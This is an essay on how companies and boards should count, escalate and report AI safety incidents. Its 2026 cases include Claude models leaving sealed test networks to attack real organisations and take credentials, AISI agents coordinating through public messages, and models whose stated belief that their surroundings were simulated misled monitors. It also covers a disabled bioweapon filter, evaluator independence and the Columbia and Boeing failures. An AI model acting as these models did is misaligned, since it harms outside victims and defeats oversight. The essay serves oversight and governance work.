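On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reported three in 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each time, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and had told the model it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems.

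In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar problem on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a security exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, a count also reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

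The figures "four in 481 million" and "9 in 43" both describe Claude models that went after real targets while trying to solve a security exercise, and both counts include Mythos 5. A director who hears the first figure will probably think the problem is too rare to discuss, while one who hears the second will think it happens about a fifth of the time.

Most of the difference comes from the denominator. Anthropic deliberately included training runs, logs from helper agents and many tests unrelated to security, so most of the 481 million transcripts could not have contained such an incident. A first scan for signs of internet access ruled out all but 9.2 million.

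The travel insurer could make its own leaks look rare in the same way. Suppose its claims agent sent 2 million emails last year and leaked files three times. The insurer could report three leaks in 2 million emails, but this kind of leak happens only when the agent receives a doctored bill. If it received 80 of those, the rate is 3 in 80.

| Count | Rate | What a board can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
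| 7 runs (4 incidents) in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | How widely Anthropic searched |
| 6 runs (3 incidents) in 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 | How often Anthropic's first search found an incident among runs that could have had internet access |
| 10 runs in 122 | 1 in 12 | How often AISI's exercise went wrong across all seven models |
| 9 runs in 43 | 1 in 5 | How often it went wrong with Mythos 5 |

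A board should ask how many times an event occurred out of the runs in which it was possible. For Anthropic's incidents, those are the runs of security exercises in which the internet was open by mistake. The figure of 141,006 runs is closer to that number than the 481 million, but it probably includes many runs in which the model had no working connection. Anthropic's July announcement doesn't give the number of runs in the misconfigured exercises.

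When Anthropic later recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to the real world, partly because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. But the results suggest that the incidents were rare mainly because the conditions were rare, and that Mythos 5 often did harm when the conditions arose. A board that knew this would pay to seal every test network, which it might not do if it had heard only the "1 in 69 million" figure.

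A denominator can also be too narrow. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model attacked the same real company in four runs. "Four out of four" would be accurate but useless, because only runs with an attack were counted. The reporting company should define the denominator by the conditions at the start of a run, such as the exercise, the network connection and the filters.

#### What belongs in the numerator

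The numerators differ too. Anthropic counted four incidents, one of which involved four runs, and left out anything less severe. AISI counted every run with an unsanctioned action, and also catalogued 19 separate actions, most of which came from one agent's sustained effort. A board paper could make the same week look better or worse by switching between incidents, runs and actions.

AISI's runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The usual 95% interval for 9 in 43 is about 11% to 35%, but this assumes that no run affected another, so the real uncertainty is larger. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its limits.

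None of these rates applies directly to the insurer. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and the insurer does not instruct its claims agent to break into networks. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The insurer's directors should first ask whether their agent can reach outside systems, and which filters are on when it does.

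A board paper should still include the 481 million figure as a measure of how extensively the company searched. It should also include the fact that the first search missed an incident, because a count can include only the incidents that somebody found.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic has filters that should stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors test models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the dangerous exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts.

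Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many vendors' checks could not have stopped even an attacker with basic technical training, who could probably have got a job with one of them as a red-teamer.

Anthropic reviewed the period in four steps:

1. A Claude model read every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
2. Anthropic excluded 757 that came from its own teams.
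3. Of the remaining 440, it excluded 378 that came from deliberate red teaming.
4. Staff read the last 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

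The third step is the weakest. If an attacker had got in as a red-teamer, their conversations would be among the 378 excluded transcripts, and staff read only 30 of those. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could have contained misuse, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Reading the other 348 would have taken less than four times the work staff had already done, so a director could reasonably have asked for it.

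The first step depends on how much the Claude model missed. A company can measure this by adding, say, 100 conversations it knows to be harmful and counting how many the model flags. Without such a test, a board that reads "we checked all 133 million exchanges" learns more about how much the company reviewed than about how reliable the review was.

#### The two messages for the board

A board needs to know both that Anthropic's staff found no clear misuse and that the company now thinks it is more likely to have similar faults it doesn't know about.

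An executive could easily report only the first message, which is about harm. That report would be accurate, but it would make the matter sound closed and leave out the second message, which is about control. For eleven months the company had believed that a safeguard was working on this traffic, and nothing in its routine had shown otherwise. The same routine may have missed other gaps, whether or not anyone exploited this one.

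The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not found it.

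The messages call for different decisions. After the first, directors might ask for a more thorough review or discuss whom to tell. After the second, they might pay for a list of every access route to the model, showing when each safeguard on each route was last tested. Engineers can automate much of this by testing every route daily with a harmless message that the filter should always block.

A gap also changes any estimate that assumed the safeguard was on. In the insurer's tests, the hospital-bill attack worked 0.5% of the time with the mail filter and the clerk in place, and 7% of the time without them. If 10% of bills took a route that avoided both safeguards, the overall rate would be:

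*90% × 0.5% + 10% × 7% = 1.15%*

Over 80 attacks a year, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 33% to about 60%. It would be higher still if fraudsters learned which route to use.

Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and has since changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". Boards should expect corrections like this. If the insurer's March paper assumed that a filter was on, and staff learn in May that it was off, the directors should receive a corrected paper as well as news of the fault.

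When a customer compares suppliers, the one with the most disclosures may not have the most problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Mowshowitz found some of the new information alarming but came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, having expected mistakes at least as bad. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The insurer can ask each supplier whether and how it has looked for gaps of this kind, and what it found.

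### A rating that changed because of uncertainty

The February correction followed from a new fact about a filter, but Anthropic's reason for changing another rating in August 2026 was less obvious. It raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organisation's systems might sabotage them, from "very low" to "low". It cited the incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence.

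The size of the change is hard to judge. Anthropic's February summary attached no probability to either label, and The Next Web's account of the August report mentions none. In an April update, Anthropic kept the old label even though it thought the risk had risen, calling the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It then changed the label in August, although it thought the argument for the old one probably still worked.

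The argument has grown from four main claims in February to eight in August. The contents list of Anthropic's report states most of them in words such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The experiments on probability words found that readers interpret such words very differently. A board that wants to know what "low" means should ask for a range, even a rough one, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year". If the testers can't give one, they can at least name the decisions that would change if the risk were "low" rather than "very low".

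#### The case for changing the label

Greater uncertainty can increase a risk even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose testers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year. After a surprising incident, they still think that figure is most likely, but they see a 20% chance that they have misunderstood the model and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The average is now:

*80% × 0.0001 + 20% × 0.001 = 0.00028*

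That is nearly three times the original estimate. When a probability starts close to zero, doubt can raise it much further than it can lower it. An unexpected incident is also evidence about the people making the estimate, just as the filter gap was evidence about Anthropic's other controls.

If a company waits for a complete explanation before it changes a rating, directors may also spend months relying on a label that its own testers doubt. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, before it had finished its analysis of the incidents.

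Later findings support the decision. Anthropic eventually concluded that the misbehaviour in its incidents was more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of it.

#### The case against

A single risk rating can't show whether the risk has grown or the testers have become less sure of their assessment. A board would respond to a growing risk by adding safeguards or restricting access, and to growing doubt by asking for more investigation.

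The change also weakens the link between the argument and the rating. An outside reader can check whether eight claims support "very low". If Anthropic argues for "very low" but publishes "low", the reader has to guess why it added one level for doubt and not two.

A raised risk label may also be hard to change back. If investigators explain the incidents next spring, the label could return to "very low" even though no model has become safer, and a director might mistake that for progress. Raising a label also requires very little of a company if no safeguard depends on it. Anthropic did pause tests and tighten its monitoring that summer, but it did so because of the incidents, weeks before it finished analysing them.

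Raising the label was the better choice when only one was available, because a director who sees an unchanged "very low" has no reason to ask questions. A company can avoid this choice by reporting likelihood and confidence on separate lines in the board paper. Anthropic might then have described its change this way: "Our best estimate has not changed, but our confidence in it has fallen from moderate to low because of four incidents that our tests did not predict. We expect to know more by the end of October." If the top of the testers' range now exceeds the board's limit, the paper should treat the limit as breached until the testers can narrow the range.

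### METR's two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two parts of the report, with very different levels of access. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

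METR's reviewers also saw extensive private data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

METR's greater access came with limits on what readers could see. In its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up their work. The insurer's directors therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for much of it. Anthropic's own directors should ask for the unredacted version so that they can check the evidence themselves.

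In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

These two conclusions are compatible. An early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it while the risk is still low, because the company needs time to prepare stronger safeguards. But a board paper that reported only "METR agrees that risk is low" would omit the model's position relative to the threshold, which might require action. The paper should give the rating and that position on separate lines. When testers can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, the board should decide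 whether to act as though it has. Doing so usually makes sense if building the safeguards would take longer than resolving the uncertainty.

The review appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. A board can use outside review to check whether the company's reasoning is sound, but such a review takes too long to guide decisions in the first week.

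### Escalation rules

An escalation rule specifies which events staff must report before the next scheduled meeting, to whom, and how soon. The board should approve the rules in advance. Otherwise the people who will have to explain an event may also be the ones who decide whether it is serious enough to report.

The three cases suggest five triggers. The deadlines here are proposals, and a company should put any legal deadlines for telling regulators or customers beside them:

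| Trigger | Case from 2026 | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A system acts without permission on people or organisations outside the company. | The incidents at Anthropic and AISI | Staff stop the system immediately. The risk committee's chair and those affected hear the same day. |
| A safeguard that the board relied on was off or didn't work. | The filter gap | The chair hears within 24 hours, even if nobody has found any harm. |
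| Another company reports an incident that could have happened here. | OpenAI's disclosure | Staff begin a search within two days and tell the chair what they are searching. |
| Something the board has heard turns out to be wrong. | Anthropic's February rating | All directors who received it get a correction within three days. |
| A rating changes, or a model may have crossed a threshold. | The August change and METR's November review | The committee hears within a week and decides whether to meet. |

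Only the first of these requires harm. If staff had needed to find misuse before reporting the filter gap, they would have had to finish reviewing 133 million exchanges first, and the board might never have heard about the gap.

Staff should be able to shut down an activity without the board's permission. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its search began. A board should list in advance what staff may switch off without asking, and agree not to blame them for a false alarm.

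Anthropic identified the three incidents on Friday 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and models had taken login credentials from some of the systems they entered. Finding the right person to call can take time, but if Anthropic already knew whom to call, the victims lost three days in which they could have protected themselves.

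AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This suggests that when a board accepts an AI risk, the minutes should record the model version and the date the acceptance expires. If the model is replaced sooner, the acceptance should lapse until testers have repeated the relevant test.

Rules can also be too broad. Directors who get an urgent message every week will stop treating such messages as urgent. Before adopting triggers, the company can test them on the past year's findings and count the urgent messages they would have produced. If the insurer's 46 findings would have led to 20 urgent messages, the triggers are probably too loose. If they would have led to none, the company should check whether the triggers would have caught the hospital-bill attack.

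### What to say while facts are missing

The first message should cover what happened, what staff have stopped, what they don't yet know, and when they will report again. It should usually leave out the cause.

In July, Anthropic relied too heavily on what its models said they believed. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it wrote that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. Its main evidence was that the models had repeatedly said so in their written reasoning. Researchers later reran parts of the record with clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude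 said it believed".

The company blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose quickly, but it could have published the July post just as quickly without saying what the models believed. AISI was more careful when it published a week after discovering its own incident. It wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. It did not have to withdraw this when it published its study of the causes on 23 October (AISI, 2026).

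Suppose the insurer's engineers find one Tuesday that the mail filter has been off. They could send this to the chair of the risk committee the same afternoon:

> The mail filter has not checked the claims agent's messages since 3 April. We found this at 10:40 today and switched off attachments at 10:55. The clerk's check was working throughout. The agent sent 1,140 messages with attachments in that time. We have read 200, chosen at random, and none sent a customer's file to the wrong person. Up to about 15 of the 1,140 could still have done so. We don't know why the filter stopped, or whether other filters have the same fault. We will finish reading the messages and report again by noon on Friday. Attachments will stay off until then.

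The message has a denominator and gives the result of the search without suggesting that the search is complete. It mentions that there may be other faults, which is the equivalent of Anthropic's second message. It also has a deadline, so the chair doesn't have to decide when to start asking questions.

A follow-up report should begin by correcting anything in the first message that has turned out to be wrong. It can then discuss causes and repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company's first announcement, reported that Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. The company had also built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the model can carry it out. Previously, it had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests were over.

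Before the board closes an incident, somebody should test each repair against the event that prompted it. Anthropic tested its new monitors this way, and the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A second kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If Anthropic had told its board only that it had added two kinds of monitor, the directors would have counted both as safeguards.

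## How findings are lost or softened before they reach the board

The engineer who knows that a monitor failed its test rarely writes to the directors. In a large company, three or four people may handle a finding before it reaches the board, and each shortens it.

Suppose the travel insurer's red team writes four pages about the hospital-bill attack. In one paragraph, the team notes that it tested only scanned bills, although most customers send photographs. The head of security cuts the report to a page and drops that paragraph, because the team will test photographs in April. The manager of the claims product, who wants to launch in March, changes "the agent leaked a customer's file" to "one test case remains open". A company lawyer deletes the sentence predicting a leak within the year, because a court might read it. The company secretary has room for two lines, so the board reads: "Security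 testing of the claims agent is well advanced. One test case remains open, and mitigation is under way."

Each of these people could defend the change, and neither sentence is plainly false. But small losses add up, and if four people each have an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, it reaches the board only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Software projects have a similar problem. Snow, Keil and Wallace found in a 2007 survey that project managers biased their status reports about 60% of the time, and were more than twice as likely to make them too optimistic as too pessimistic. The security chiefs described the same habit when they estimated that 40% of their peers filter board reports. Both figures depend on what people suspected or were willing to admit.

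Lawyers sometimes keep findings from being written down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations, because breach victims might obtain the document and use it in court. This protects the company in a lawsuit but can leave directors with no written account of what to repair.

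### The slide about Columbia's wing

A piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during its launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers from NASA and its contractors assessed whether the damage was dangerous and concluded that it wasn't. As the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

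The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August. It draws on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, of a slide from the engineers' briefing on 24 January. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This meant that a computer model called Crater had predicted deeper damage than small pieces of foam caused in tests, so its predictions seemed cautious. A busy manager could instead read the title as good news about the wing.

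The last lines of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was about 640 times larger than the test pieces, so the tests were a poor guide to whether Crater's predictions were cautious for this impact. That undermined the slide's title, but readers came to the volumes last and had to do the division themselves. The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times. Tufte pointed out that the meaning ranged from a detectable difference in a calibration test to damage that could kill everyone on board.

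The manager who heard this briefing summarised it aloud to the mission's senior managers later that morning. Engineers told the investigators that management had focused on the conclusion that the shuttle was safe rather than on the large uncertainties behind it. The engineers had also tried and failed three times to get photographs of the wing in orbit. The investigators wrote that these engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

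The slide was only partly to blame. The engineers had reached a reassuring conclusion, and the slide was about the wing's tiles, while the fatal hole was in the wing's front edge, which was made of a different material. A better slide could still have changed a decision. If it had opened with "This foam is 640 times larger than anything we tested, so we don't know how badly it damaged the wing", the managers would have had an obvious reason to order the photographs. The investigators judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

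### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

NASA's managers at least received a weakened warning. Boeing's directors had no regular way to receive one.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty data from one sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Shareholders sued the directors for failing in their duty of oversight, using internal documents that Boeing had to hand over. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim go ahead. At that early stage, the court had to accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true. On that basis, it described these gaps:

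- No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and none of the committees' charters mentioned it. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk.
- The board had no regular time on its agenda for aircraft safety.
- Managers had no duty to report on safety to the board. When they did mention it, they chose the occasion and the content.
- Employees' safety complaints had no route to the board.

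After the first crash, the directors took more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. The court rejected the idea that a regulator's approval of the aircraft could replace the board's own oversight.

The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no trial tested the allegations. But the minutes and agendas still show that a board can receive hundreds of pages a year and hear about safety only when an executive thinks to raise it. The furniture shop's directors could check for the same gap by searching the past year's agendas for mentions of the refund agent and noting who added each one.

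### What OpenAI's directors didn't hear

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. Helen Toner, one of those who left, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he repeatedly gave it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

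In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported two more specific cases in The Wall Street Journal. Altman had told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test from an employee in a corridor, after a long board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

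Altman disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, answered that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. That finding doesn't establish whether the directors had received accurate safety information, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. Executives also had a plausible reason not to tell the board about ChatGPT, since many at the company saw it as a minor release of an existing model. This makes the case more useful to other boards, because it shows why the people launching a product shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether the launch is important.

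David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Neither statement identifies a softened finding. Still, a board should ask questions after such a departure, because the person who writes the safety reports sees both the test results and the final wording. The committee can interview anyone who leaves such a job, without executives in the room, and ask which sentences changed between drafts and who changed them.

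### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Uncertainty can also disappear between a private document and a public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

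METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader would think the company had ruled out a factor of two, which it had not.

Anthropic may have cut the detail to protect confidential figures, but it could have published "probably just under two, but possibly above" without revealing how it made the estimate. Anyone preparing a summary for directors can check for lost uncertainty by finding every "plausible", "probably" and "we are unsure" in the original and asking whether a reader of the summary would still know about the doubt.

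### A reporting line around the product team

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. An AI company can do something similar by having the head of testing report to the risk committee as well as to an executive. The committee should approve that person's appointment, pay and dismissal, and meet them privately at least twice a year.

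A separate reporting line helps with the claims manager's edits, because the manager could comment on the red team's summary but not rewrite it. It doesn't help if the testers still need the product team's permission to use the system, or if engineers stop telling them about problems for fear of what the committee will hear. It can also become a formality. If the head of testing has met the committee alone six times and never disagreed with the executives, the directors should ask for an example of something the two sides argued about.

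### Technical directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Boeing's settlement required the company to add a director with relevant safety experience. OpenAI took a similar step in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work there, joined its non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. Christiano also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director who already holds these views is likely to ask follow-up questions that non-experts miss.

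But an expert director still depends on what staff bring to the meeting, and other directors may stop asking questions once an expert can do it for them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the arrangement works, because committee discussions are private. Christiano accepts part of this point, arguing that the world should judge OpenAI and its rivals by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

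The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an outside review. This could be valuable if they doubted a report, because they hold no stake in the company and don't run its products. It isn't clear that they have ever used this power, and Anthropic describes METR's reviews as work the company itself arranged. Trustees are also unlikely to demand a review of a problem they haven't heard about, so the power depends on the same reporting it is meant to check. The Trust could publish one sentence a year stating whether it had required a review and, if so, of what.

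### Letting staff read the full report

Anthropic let its Stress-Testing Team, an internal review group, and technical staff more broadly read the text it removed from its public sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It did the same for its 2025 pilot report, and also asked that team and METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

The insurer could send every board paper about the claims agent back to the red team a week before the meeting and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. The answers should go to the committee's chair as well as the paper's author. This takes little effort and makes it much harder to soften a finding unnoticed, because the engineer who ran the test can read the final text.

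Employees who notice an error in the board report may be reluctant to point it out because they own shares in the company or worry about their next promotion. Sharing the report widely also increases the risk of a leak, which matters if it describes a working attack. In that case, the company can limit the details of the attack to a few people and let everyone who worked on the test read the conclusions.

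### Evaluators inside the company

The terms on which outside evaluators work with AI developers have changed quickly. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November 2025 OpenAI model, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its results. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators desks in their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish conclusions about it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team's access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

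OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each working within an agreed scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them, or teach their successors to do the same. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

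| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks on site |
| **Scope** | Wide access, like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Training, tests and internal use of models, within agreed limits | OpenAI's internal tests of how models behave after training |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. |

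OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which is a lower standard than Altman set.

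#### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how such terms work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

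Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. This is much better than removing evidence without saying so, because readers know roughly what is missing.

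Halfway through METR's evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a bad result. But a company that can cancel a check can avoid a finding without redacting anything, so a board that receives an evaluator's report should also ask for the original plan and compare the two.

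METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment doesn't remove that pressure, because an evaluator needs access to do its work.

#### Are these evaluators independent enough?

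Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if held to the standards of a financial auditor. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

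These points are strong if METR is meant to act like a bank supervisor, since a bank can't make its supervisor leave. They count for less if its role is to find things the company missed, since a vulnerability is worth finding regardless of who the testers' friends are. According to Bot Mutiny, a three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live systems, though METR hadn't verified this.

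*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes reducing the reliance on trust by having evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and cites METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as a good but imperfect example.

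A developer's own directors don't need to wait for this. They can ask the evaluators to brief the committee in private, without executives present, and to show it the redacted evidence. They should also record what the company will do about each finding, by when, and why it rejected any recommendation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions, and wider access wouldn't solve that.

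### A Claude model's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic has also published a Claude model's criticism of the company's August report. The criticism includes a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. Any Claude model would have one, because Anthropic trains Claude models and the report assesses how dangerous they are.

A model can compare every sentence of a summary with the body of a 186-page report in much less time than METR's reviewers need, and it has no career to protect. It is well suited to finding a dropped "modest" or a missing survey answer. It is much less useful for judging whether Claude models hide dangerous goals, since a model that hid such goals could write a reassuring review. Training may also have given it the same blind spots as the people whose work it checks.

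Publishing the criticism was still a good decision, because readers can check each point against the report without having to trust the reviewer. The insurer could do the same with a draft board paper by having models from two suppliers review it, then giving the committee their main objections alongside the authors' answers. It should first check that its contracts allow staff to put the paper into those models.

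### What a good filter keeps

All these remedies could leave directors with too much to read. The insurer's red team has 46 findings. If the board divided half an hour equally among them, each would get about 39 seconds, and the hospital-bill attack would get no more time than a spelling mistake in an error message. An executive could hide a serious finding by sending all 46. Directors also have other risks to oversee, and they rely on staff to decide what matters.

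This is a good argument for filtering, but not for letting the product team do it alone or without rules. The committee should approve the rules, and somebody outside the product team should apply them. Whatever else they leave out, they should keep:

- **Any large difference between the test and real use.** The size of Columbia's foam belonged at the top of the slide.
- **Disagreement among the people who know the system.** If the red team would delay the launch and the product manager wouldn't, the board should read both reasons.
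- **Tests that nobody ran.** This includes tests that somebody planned and then cancelled, such as the check of Anthropic's computing power.
- **Results outside the board's limits.** Staff shouldn't remove these because a repair is under way.
- **Corrections to anything the board has already heard.**

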